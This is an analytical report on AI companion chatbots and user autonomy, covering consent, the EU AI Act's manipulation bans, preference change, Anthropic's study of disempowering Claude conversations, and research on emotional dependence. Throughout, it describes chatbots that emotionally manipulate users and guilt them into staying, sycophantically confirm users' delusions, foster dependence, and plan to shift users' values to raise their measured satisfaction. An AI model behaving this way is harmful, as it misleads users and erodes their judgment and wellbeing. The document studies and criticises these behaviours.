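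Such cases are difficult because, in the paper's words, they "present as consent". A woman whose partner controls her may state her decision firmly. A user who has gradually handed her judgment to a chatbot may be entirely satisfied. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that people seldom experience attachment as becoming dependent, because to them things seem to be going well. The argument also covers manipulated users, since someone who has not noticed an influence will describe the resulting choice as her own. The paper concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosure alone cannot solve the problem. Developers should look at how the user reached her decision, including whether she had real alternatives and whether she could disagree.

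The examples are convincing, but the conclusion that users' agreement is worthless is too strong. Suppose 95% of users who think for themselves say they are happy with their chatbot, and so do 95% of those who have handed over their judgment. A user saying she is happy would then be no evidence that she is thinking for herself or that she is dependent. If the second figure were 60%, her answer would be some evidence that she is thinking for herself. The paper offers an ethical framework but no data of this kind, so it cannot support its conclusion.

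A company could use the argument to dismiss anyone who objects to its decisions. It could discount whatever users say, since a contented user may be dependent and a protesting user may be too attached to judge. Xu and colleagues try to prevent this by asking developers to treat a user's account of her own situation as evidence, not a symptom, and to let her contest the system's assessment with real effect. These safeguards are the better part of the proposal, though they fit awkwardly with the claim that her agreement is not evidence.

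They also limit what a developer may do about attachment. The paper recommends a calm tone, brevity, no endearments, and gentle, early intervention when attachment is forming. If a developer silently applied this to a man who has had a year of warmth, it would be doing the same thing as in the distancing example. He can contest the assessment only if somebody tells him about it.

### Policies, instructions, settings and review

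Companies could improve on a single click at sign-up in several ways.

The least demanding kind is general consent to a published policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Nobody can approve every design choice, and a clear public document lets journalists and researchers check the company's conduct even if most users never open it. General consent can cover what a reasonable user would expect anyway, such as a friendly default tone or a crisis line's number in reply to a suicidal message, but not surprises. The man could not tell from a promise to "support users' wellbeing" that his chatbot might become cold toward him, and if the company rewrites the policy after he has become attached, his earlier acceptance does not cover the new version.

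Users could also give advance instructions, such as "warn me if I rely on you too much". Ulysses gave one when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly write down, while they are well, how they want to be treated in an episode. An advance instruction has unusual authority because the person gives it herself, ideally before the influence has had much effect. A warning that might otherwise be paternalistic is more acceptable when she has asked for it.

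Such an instruction needs a trigger that the user can recognise later. "More than two hours a night, three nights in a week" is specific enough, whereas "too much" leaves the decision to the developer. The chatbot also needs memory to detect the pattern across conversations, and that memory raises a separate privacy question.

Consent is harder to interpret when a user changes her mind. If she has asked the app to lock her out at midnight, and at midnight insists that it let her in, someone has to decide which request to follow. A warning doesn't raise this problem, because she can read it and carry on. A sensible compromise is to let her cancel the lock with a day's delay, so that she stays in control but can't undo it on impulse. She has consented only to what she asked for. Asking for a warning does not give the chatbot permission to become colder, and it should still respond to an emergency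 even if she has asked it never to mention her reliance on it.

An opt-in setting can legitimise stronger influence, such as a jealous character or a nagging coach, than the other methods can, because the user chooses the specific behaviour and can turn it off. The setting has to be off by default and described honestly, and users should keep the rest of the product if they turn it off. If a company offers "deep connection" and delivers guilt trips, users have not consented to the guilt trips. Opting in is also a weaker justification where the risk of harm is greatest, since the people who most want a possessive companion may include those it would harm.

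Later review means telling people afterwards what the company did and letting them accept or reverse it. Psychologists who mislead volunteers in an experiment normally explain the deception at the end, and Facebook could have done the same after its 2012 experiment. Review can justify continuing an influence and can expose mistakes, and it suits the reversible measures that Xu and colleagues prefer. It cannot make the original act consensual, just as a patient's being glad that a surgeon removed her appendix without asking does not mean she consented to the operation. The answers will also be biased if the company surveys only its current users, because those who disliked the influence most may have left, and some of those who stayed may approve of the influence because of its effect on them.

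### Children and people in crisis

Consent does less to justify emotional influence when the user is a child. The European Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child, and considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems and less able to understand the intentions behind them. Xu and colleagues add that the main risk may never show in any one conversation, because thousands of ordinary exchanges can teach a child what to expect of a relationship before she is able to question it. They therefore accept age as a reason for extra protection from the start.

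Parents can give permission on a child's behalf, but their permission should not make manipulative design acceptable, because parents understand such design little better than anyone else and are not its targets. The developer needs to show that the design is suitable for children, regardless of who has agreed to it. Age still matters, since a 16-year-old can understand a good deal and her refusal deserves weight. Requiring a parent's permission for every sensitive conversation could also keep a teenager from talking about abuse at home.

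In an emergency, doctors may treat a patient who is unable to consent if waiting would be dangerous. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may interrupt a conversation about suicide to urge the user to call for help, whatever settings she has chosen. This permission covers only what the emergency requires and ends when the emergency does. Xu and colleagues similarly want acute danger to override everything else, but they object to sending every conversation with a chronically ill user to a crisis procedure. They also want any assessment of the user to expire when the situation ends. Someone can be upset and still able to decide. A woman crying over her divorce, for example, can say whether she wants advice or company, and the chatbot may not change its personality for the next six months because she had one bad night.

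### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

EU law bans some manipulation outright, whatever the user clicked. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
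- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they too materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Under this ban, regulators do not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission does not consider loneliness such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

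The law can apply even if no one at the company intended the manipulation. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, although it exempts incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The law can also apply when the influence is not hidden. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, which could include an open plea at bedtime.

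The harm threshold excludes most emotional influence from the ban. In judging whether harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it builds up, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide, but not one whose human-like features keep users more engaged and are not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Twenty minutes of lost sleep would almost certainly not meet the threshold, but the same plea every night for a year might, if the user was becoming ill from exhaustion.

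A change in feeling alone does not trigger the prohibition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which concerns behaviour and decisions. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged lawmakers to cover people's preferences as well, since preferences and behaviour influence each other. The final text refers only to behaviour, though the Commission's guidelines also include effects on opinions and beliefs.

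One example in the European Commission's guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission does not mention whether the users agreed. A company could therefore secretly influence people for their own good, meet none of the five conditions of consent, and still comply with Article 5. Other EU laws might prohibit this, including consumer law, which does not require significant harm.

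### Could a general chatbot count as treatment?

Under Recital 29, the bans should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if practitioners follow the applicable law and medical standards. One example of these requirements is explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. Consent is thus part of what makes medical treatment acceptable, but it does not extend the exception to practices that are not treatment.

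A general chatbot such as ChatGPT would have difficulty relying on this. Many people use such chatbots for something like therapy, but that alone does not give the product a medical purpose. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* explains that EU law decides whether software is a medical device largely from its intended purpose, judged by evidence such as the maker's instructions and advertising. Software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device. The boundary is blurred because an app that manages depression and one that supports wellbeing may offer the same mood diary and exercises, and a product can have both medical and non-medical purposes.

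The allowance does not mention medical devices, so a chatbot that is not a medical device might in principle qualify. But a company that tells users its chatbot is no substitute for a therapist can hardly tell a regulator that it was providing psychological treatment. If the company claims a medical purpose, it must follow the rules for medical devices. Where those rules require an outside assessment, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also apply from August 2028. The company would also need users' explicit consent to the treatment itself, which acceptance of general terms does not provide.

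A clinic that treated depression with a chatbot built on a general model could plausibly rely on the recital if it explained the techniques to patients, obtained their explicit consent and had clinicians supervise. The model's developer could not extend those patients' consent to the millions of people who use its ordinary chatbot.

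## Whether users' feelings and values remain their own

Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for six months may come to want different things from life. She may care less about seeing her friends, for example, and have less patience with people who disagree with her. It is unclear whether these new preferences are her own if the chatbot helped form them.

People get most of their values from parents, friends, books and chance events, so a chatbot's influence does not by itself mean that a user's feelings and values are no longer their own. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a paper on how generative AI affects people's relationship with themselves, accepts that people always form desires in relation to others, and that a companion chatbot may help some users explore something about themselves. Its concern is software that predicts or draws out a person's desires before she has formed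 them herself.

### Reflective endorsement and its circularity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that on most accounts, an autonomous person is competent, which includes being able to reason and control herself, and acts on desires, values and feelings that are in some sense her own. In Harry Frankfurt's account of this second part, which is the best known, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it. A violinist who is glad that she wants to practise acts on her own desire when she does, while a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes acts on a desire he disowns when he lights one.

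Reflective endorsement extends this idea to influence. On this view, an influence on a person's feelings respects her autonomy if she would approve of it once she understood it and thought it over. If the woman in the leaving example stays online and is annoyed with herself for feeling guilty, this view explains what is wrong.

Frankfurt's approach has more trouble with influence whose effects the user comes to approve of. Suppose a companion app gradually teaches a user that people who love you never criticise you, and she comes to prefer the chatbot to her sister. She asks herself whether this change is for the better, compares how often each of them criticises her, and approves. Her approval is sincere, but she got the standard from the app. Critics have long pointed out that manipulation can corrupt a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. She could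 check those judgments against higher ones, but the app may have shaped these too, so the checking would never end.

The same circle arises when a developer thinks the influence is good for people. Suppose the man in the distancing example says after six months that he is glad he became less attached. The developer cannot treat this as proof that the distancing was right, because the distancing may have changed what he wants from a conversation.

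The circle is rarely complete, however. An app that changes whose company a user prefers probably leaves many of her other values unchanged, and she can judge the new preference by those. If she still believes she should visit her sister when her sister is ill, she has some basis for questioning it.

Other philosophers, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, look at how a person came to have her values. They argue that if she acquired them through a process that prevented her from thinking critically, her present approval does not make them her own. This approach requires some way of telling good ways of acquiring values from bad ones.

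### Adaptive preferences and affective self-alienation

The fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour is a well-known example of a preference with a bad history. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called a preference that adjusts to what is available an adaptive preference. The fox's preference cannot justify keeping the grapes from him, because he would have been better off with them and lost interest only because he could not get them. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would not harm him, since he no longer wants them.

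A lonely man might similarly decide that spending time with people is overrated. A company could not use his opinion to show that its chatbot is as good for him as friends would be, but it would also be unfair to blame the chatbot for loneliness he felt before he used it.

Elster thought that deliberately training oneself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do, could be perfectly rational. He called this character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes it from adaptive preferences by covert influence, meaning that an adaptive preference has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox, for example, could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he accepted that he thought so only because they were out of reach.

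To judge whether a user's preference for her chatbot is her own, we might ask whether she would keep it after learning how she acquired it. This differs from the disclosure test, which asks whether she would be upset. Suppose she learns that the app favoured replies that made her friends seem tiresome, and she starts to miss them. Her preference then depended on her not knowing. If her preference doesn't change, the result is less clear, because the app may also have taught her not to mind.

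In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems can change people by acting directly on their feelings. They describe affective self-alienation as a gradual process in which a person's emotional responses stop reflecting her own history of judging what matters and come to reflect the system's influence. They compare this to adaptive preferences, though those usually form through a person's beliefs, options or social circumstances.

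Emotions also direct attention, which makes this harm hard to notice. A woman who used to feel a pang when she missed a friend's birthday may stop feeling it, and then stop noticing birthdays. She has lost the feeling that would have made her notice something was missing, and her new responses seem natural because they are what she feels.

Ifländer and colleagues describe a plausible harm but do not measure how often it happens. Ordinary life can produce the same pattern. New parents, for example, often stop caring about things that used to matter to them, and few people would call them alienated from themselves.

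Because people may not notice the change, Ifländer and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rely only on what users report at the time. Researchers could also assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot, or interview them again after a month without it. If many users then said they had missed their friends without realising it, that would be good evidence of self-alienation.

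A chatbot may also change how people understand the values they already have. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 20 participants compared charts of their self-reported values with charts of the values a language model attributed to them, and could read the model's reasons. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. One thought it might have picked up "what I really believe versus what I want". If the model was right, it helped that person understand themselves, but a convincing mistake would have given them a false picture of the values they would use to judge its influence. The study is too small to show how often either happens.

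### Earlier values and later values

Suppose a woman rates an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 4. After months of influence from a companion app, she rates the chatbot evening at 9 and the evening with friends still at 8, so she stays in with the chatbot. The influence has improved her evenings from 8 to 9 by her later values, but worsened them from 8 to 4 by her earlier ones. Both calculations are correct, so whether the influence was good for her depends on which values we use to judge it.

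Judging the app by the user's later values is too permissive, because the app could pass without making the chatbot any more enjoyable. If it lowered her score for an evening with friends from 8 to 3, she would prefer an evening with the chatbot that she scores at 4, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Judging each evening by the values she has at the time may seem fairer, but the result then depends on the period considered. Suppose she spends her one free evening a week with the chatbot, and her scores for these evenings average 6 over the first 12 weeks, while her values are changing. An evening with her friends would have scored 8, so she loses 2 points a week, or 24 in all. After that she scores the chatbot evenings at 9 and gains 1 point a week, so the influence breaks even in week 36. A system that maximised her satisfaction over a month would leave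 her values alone, but one that maximised it over a year would change them. The calculation also assumes that an 8 in January and a 9 in December measure the same thing.

Judging an influence by a person's earlier values protects the woman from the app, but it would also rule out successful therapy. Suppose a man with social anxiety rates an evening at home 8 and an evening with friends 4. After months of therapy, he rates an evening with friends 9 and goes out. By his earlier values, the therapy has lowered his evenings from 8 to 4, the same drop the app caused for the woman.

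One reply is that his earlier values included a wish to become less anxious. Many clients start with such a wish, and a better rule would take it into account. But some people start therapy because they cannot sleep, or because a partner insists, and come to value things they had no wish to value. A rule that judged these changes by their earlier values would exclude some of the best results of therapy.

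### The general problem

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard models give a person a single reward function, which scores what happens to her. This model gives her a separate reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ (including her preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the AI's actions can change θ. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way for the AI to act is best under every reward function she could come to have.

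In their main example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him one. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction, as he scores it at each step, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

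Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would object to what the AI does to Bob, and many would welcome what it does to Diana. The woman with the companion app and the man in therapy are a similar pair.

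Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for judging such changes. The table applies the rules to that pair, assuming neither person's values would have changed without the influence.

| Rule | Values that count | Verdict on both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Approves if the new evenings go on for long enough |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Approves |
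| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Rejects |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the influence | Rejects |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | Rejects |
| Myopic reward | Present values, looking only at the next step | Rejects, because the first new evening scores 4 and not 8 |
| Privileged reward | A set that someone has chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice |
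| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Rejects, because the earlier values object |

Only privileged reward could distinguish the two cases, and only if someone chose to score the woman's case by her earlier values and the man's by his later ones. That person would need a reason other than the scores for making that choice.

Judging by initial values has further problems. If a therapy chatbot learns what its client Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns and make it harder for him to change his mind. The rule also fails to prevent influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

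Carroll and colleagues propose unambiguous desirability, which permits an influence only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. It is the safest of the eight rules, but they concede that it may often allow the AI only to do nothing. They conclude that designers must either accept this much caution or make difficult moral judgments about which influences are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no data from real users, but they can still show that a rule can fail, since that takes only one counterexample.

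Later work has looked for ways to make those judgments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that holding people to their current values may prevent experiences that would have transformed them. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. If the woman's earlier values have weight w and her later values 1 − w, a chatbot evening scores 4w + 9(1 − w). This is more than 8 only if w is below 0.2, so she should reject the influence if her earlier values have more than a fifth of the weight. But with the same weights, the man should also reject his therapy. And if a company can create a person's later values, giving those values weight lets the company influence how its own conduct is judged.

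*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes a more promising approach, distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral preferences by how they came about. If someone changes her mind because she thought harder about a question, an AI system should follow her new view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that developers measure and govern their systems' influence on how preferences form. Neither paper offers a finished method, but both approaches require information that the scores leave out.

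That information distinguishes the app from the therapist. The therapist tells the man what she is trying to do, he can disagree with her, and he will no longer need her if she succeeds, whereas the app gives the woman no such explanation and benefits from her staying. The judgments should change if these facts do. A therapist who quietly taught her clients to distrust everyone else would be doing wrong, whatever they later said about her. A chatbot might help a woman realise that she had been seeing certain friends only out of duty, and her new preference for staying in could then be entirely her own.

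### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude suggest

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act for themselves, but describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed. The first large study of how a general chatbot might weaken users' judgment comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that they did not have to read them.

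By the paper's definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Deferring to someone or losing a skill is not enough, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered. Because a conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured whether it was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

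| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | A user relies on Claude for moral judgments and trusts no other guidance | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
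| Action | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, at about 0.076% of conversations, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily at that rate. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Signs that a distortion had actually happened were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority, though this is only a correlation.

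The classifiers were themselves versions of Claude. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient measure, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

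Errors also matter more when what is being counted is rare. If Opus wrongly rated reality distortion as severe in one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Those with signs that users had made value judgments or taken actions that were not really their own got a lower share than average. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then written things like "it wasn't me".

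The reversal is weaker evidence of regret than it first appears. The researchers often identified these cases because users expressed regret, and people who regret taking advice tend to rate it poorly. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was happy with the result would probably not have been counted. The ratings therefore show that some users approved of their conversations less once things had gone wrong, but not that most people who act on such advice regret it.

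Reality distortion was the exception. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above average. This is the circularity problem in real data, since a person who wrongly believes that Claude has helped her uncover a conspiracy has good reason to be grateful to it. A developer that treated her approval as evidence that the conversation had gone well would be relying on the false belief behind that approval.

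Training on approval could reinforce such behaviour, so the researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, which suggests that training with this reward model would neither strongly encourage the behaviour on these prompts nor correct it.

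The study was also limited to one company's product and to single conversations, so it could not follow a user whose judgment changed over months. It would also miss cases where users never returned to express regret. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common during 2025, but this could reflect changes in who left ratings or in how openly people discussed their problems. About 60% of the December conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may behave differently. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it published unflattering results.

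The study covers false beliefs in more depth than borrowed values. It is easier to check whether a plot exists than to find out what someone values. The researchers found no confirmed case of value judgment distortion in the December sample, but they point out that people may take years to realise they have lost themselves in a relationship.

### Does voluntary deference excuse the developer?

Anthropic's summary stresses that the users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated". They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. By this account, Claude went along with people when they gave up their judgment, but did not push them to do so.

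That is a partial defence, because adults defer to doctors, priests and older sisters, and respecting their autonomy includes respecting their choice to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who freely chooses a life of obedience is still autonomous, but a theory that rules out every such life risks counting people as autonomous only when they live in ways its supporters approve of. A chatbot that answered every personal question with "what do you think?" would also be maddening. In the test with artificial prompts, the software that judged the replies sometimes scored the same advice as less disempowering if it included a phrase such as "but you know best", although such a phrase hardly changes who is making the decision.

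But asking a question doesn't mean agreeing to be misled. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her husband wants an honest opinion, and Claude misleads her if it calls him a narcissist after hearing only her side. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common source of reality distortion was sycophantic validation of what users already believed. Users' willingness to trust Claude makes the fault worse in these cases, just as a doctor has to be more careful when a patient says "whatever you think best."

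Xu and colleagues point out that deference can also grow gradually. A man might ask a chatbot to check one text message to his girlfriend in March and by August be unable to write to her without it. He would have agreed to every step without ever deciding to let a chatbot run his side of the relationship. The company may be able to see this pattern when he can't, and its choices about how warm the chatbot is and what it remembers may have made the pattern more likely.

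Colburn mentions a case in which deference seems fully autonomous. Someone who has failed to change her own preferences asks an expert to change them covertly. She knows what she has asked for and why, even though she does not know each technique. A user who agrees in advance that a chatbot may steer her away from brooding is in a similar position, and the developer can reasonably rely on her agreement.

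When a user chooses to defer to an AI, that weakens the charge of manipulation more than the charge of carelessness. The developer is still responsible for whether the advice is honest and for patterns of reliance it can detect. Claude does not have to refuse such requests for help. If a user asks for a message ending a relationship, Claude can ask what she most wants her partner to understand, then write a draft that says so. If she asks who was right, it can give an opinion and point out that it has heard only one side. In an emergency, it should put her safety first. Sharma and colleagues warn that trying to protect someone's independence at such a moment could do harm.

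They also suggest that chatbots could remember a user's values and check in with her from time to time. A chatbot that knows she wanted to stay close to her sister could remind her of that when she is about to send an angry message. But it could also hold her to her earlier values after she has changed her mind for good reasons. It would be better for the chatbot to ask whether the relationship still matters to her than to assume it does.

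## Emotional dependence and the duties it creates

A person can be very fond of a chatbot without letting it make their decisions, and the reverse is also possible. Fondness raises a separate question about what a company owes to people who would find it hard to do without its product.

### Reliance, attachment, dependence and exploitation

A widower might start using a chatbot for recipes and questions about his medication. At first this is ordinary reliance, and he would be annoyed if the chatbot stopped working, as he would be if his bus route closed. After some months he has become attached to it. He looks forward to talking to this particular chatbot in the evenings and would be sad to lose it. The attachment may do him good, for example if he sleeps better and is more cheerful when his daughter visits.

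A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if he needs it to cope with his feelings, he cannot easily cut down, and other parts of his life suffer, perhaps because he now puts off seeing his daughter. The company exploits his dependence if it takes unfair advantage of it, for example by doubling his subscription price because it can see that he will never cancel. Dependence, unlike reliance or attachment, is harmful by definition, though it may be nobody's fault. Exploitation wrongs the user even if he pays without complaint.

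The time a person spends with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they have a problematic emotional dependence on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that people who use chatbots for similar amounts of time may be enjoying them casually or relying on them heavily to manage their emotions. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026), better signs are loss of control, distress, and reliance that displaces offline activities the person values. A man who chats for twenty minutes a day may be unable to face work without doing so, while a housebound woman who chats for two hours may show none of these signs.

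Grief is also weak evidence of dependence, since people grieve for dogs and for colleagues who move away. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), suggests looking at whether the person adapts. Being miserable for a fortnight after an update and then adapting is an understandable reaction to a loss. But if someone repeatedly fails to adapt, so that the distress lasts or interferes with daily life, they may have a problem that the strength of the bond alone would not predict. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not as a syndrome.

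### Why being needed gives a company power

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, ask what makes a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate. Most of them worked at Google, which builds such assistants. They use "emotional dependence" loosely, for attachment so strong that parting with the technology is emotionally difficult or impossible. Such dependence reduces a person's freedom to decide, because leaving no longer feels like an acceptable option, even if the rest of her life is unharmed.

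They also describe material dependence, where leaving would cause the user practical problems. A visually impaired man might decide not to join a programme that helps people find their way around a city, because his assistant already does this and he expects it to keep working. If the company drops the feature, he has neither the assistant's help nor the programme's.

In each case the company can make decisions that seriously affect the user, who can do little to affect the company. A friend who treats you badly risks making you angry and losing the friendship. A chatbot, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings that a user could hurt, and the company that runs it may not notice when one user leaves.

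Suppose the widower would have paid £10 a month when he signed up and would now pay £60 rather than lose the chatbot. Some of the extra £50 may reflect how much he enjoys it, and charging for enjoyment is ordinary business. The rest is what he would pay to avoid the pain of losing it, and the company can collect that money without improving the chatbot. It could also rely on his reluctance to leave when it shows him advertisements or asks for more of his private data. He has very little power to resist a price rise alone, though users can recover some by acting together, as they did when their protests brought GPT-4o back in August 2025.

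When users depend emotionally on an AI system, the company that runs it has power over them, whether or not it wanted that power. This power is a reason for special duties even before anyone has abused it, much as a doctor has duties to patients she doesn't intend to harm.

### How common dependence is

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to what this section calls dependence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

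*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a far higher figure, from a survey of 1,000 users in which a questionnaire classed 76% as lightly to moderately dependent. This is hardly comparable with OpenAI's figure. OpenAI searched for serious signs in what people wrote, so it would miss anyone who never mentioned their attachment, while the questionnaire counted mild cases that may not trouble anybody.

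In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used software to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or the chatbot using pet names. It focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Among about 6,000 of these users, most triggered a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

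Emotional cues became less common or stayed level for most of the heavy users the researchers could follow, but became more common for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had caused this increase or an event in the users' lives had, such as a divorce.

In a survey with 4,076 replies, only a minority of respondents thought of ChatGPT as a friend. An average over all users would therefore be of little use for understanding this minority, who matter most here.

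### The four-week trial of March 2025

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial, so it can show what a particular design causes. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which they defined as distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

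People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent at the end, even after allowing for their scores at the start. Newspapers repeat this result most often, but it is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because nobody assigned these participants to use the chatbot more. A participant who quarrelled with her husband in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

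The comparison between designs is better evidence. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, people using the engaging voice scored an estimated 0.11 points lower than those using text. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, reports that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

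That is only partly reassuring, because the analysis compared people who had talked for equally long. The engaging voice made people talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with just over 4 for text. If a design does harm by keeping people talking, this comparison leaves out part of that harm.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the trial completed it, and those who left may have reacted differently. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for three hours every night. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people, but no group went without a chatbot for comparison, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

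### What happens when a model seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the design question more directly. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings, talking about itself and showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

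They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it about either personal matters or British politics for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones. Unless otherwise noted, differences are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
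|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 higher |
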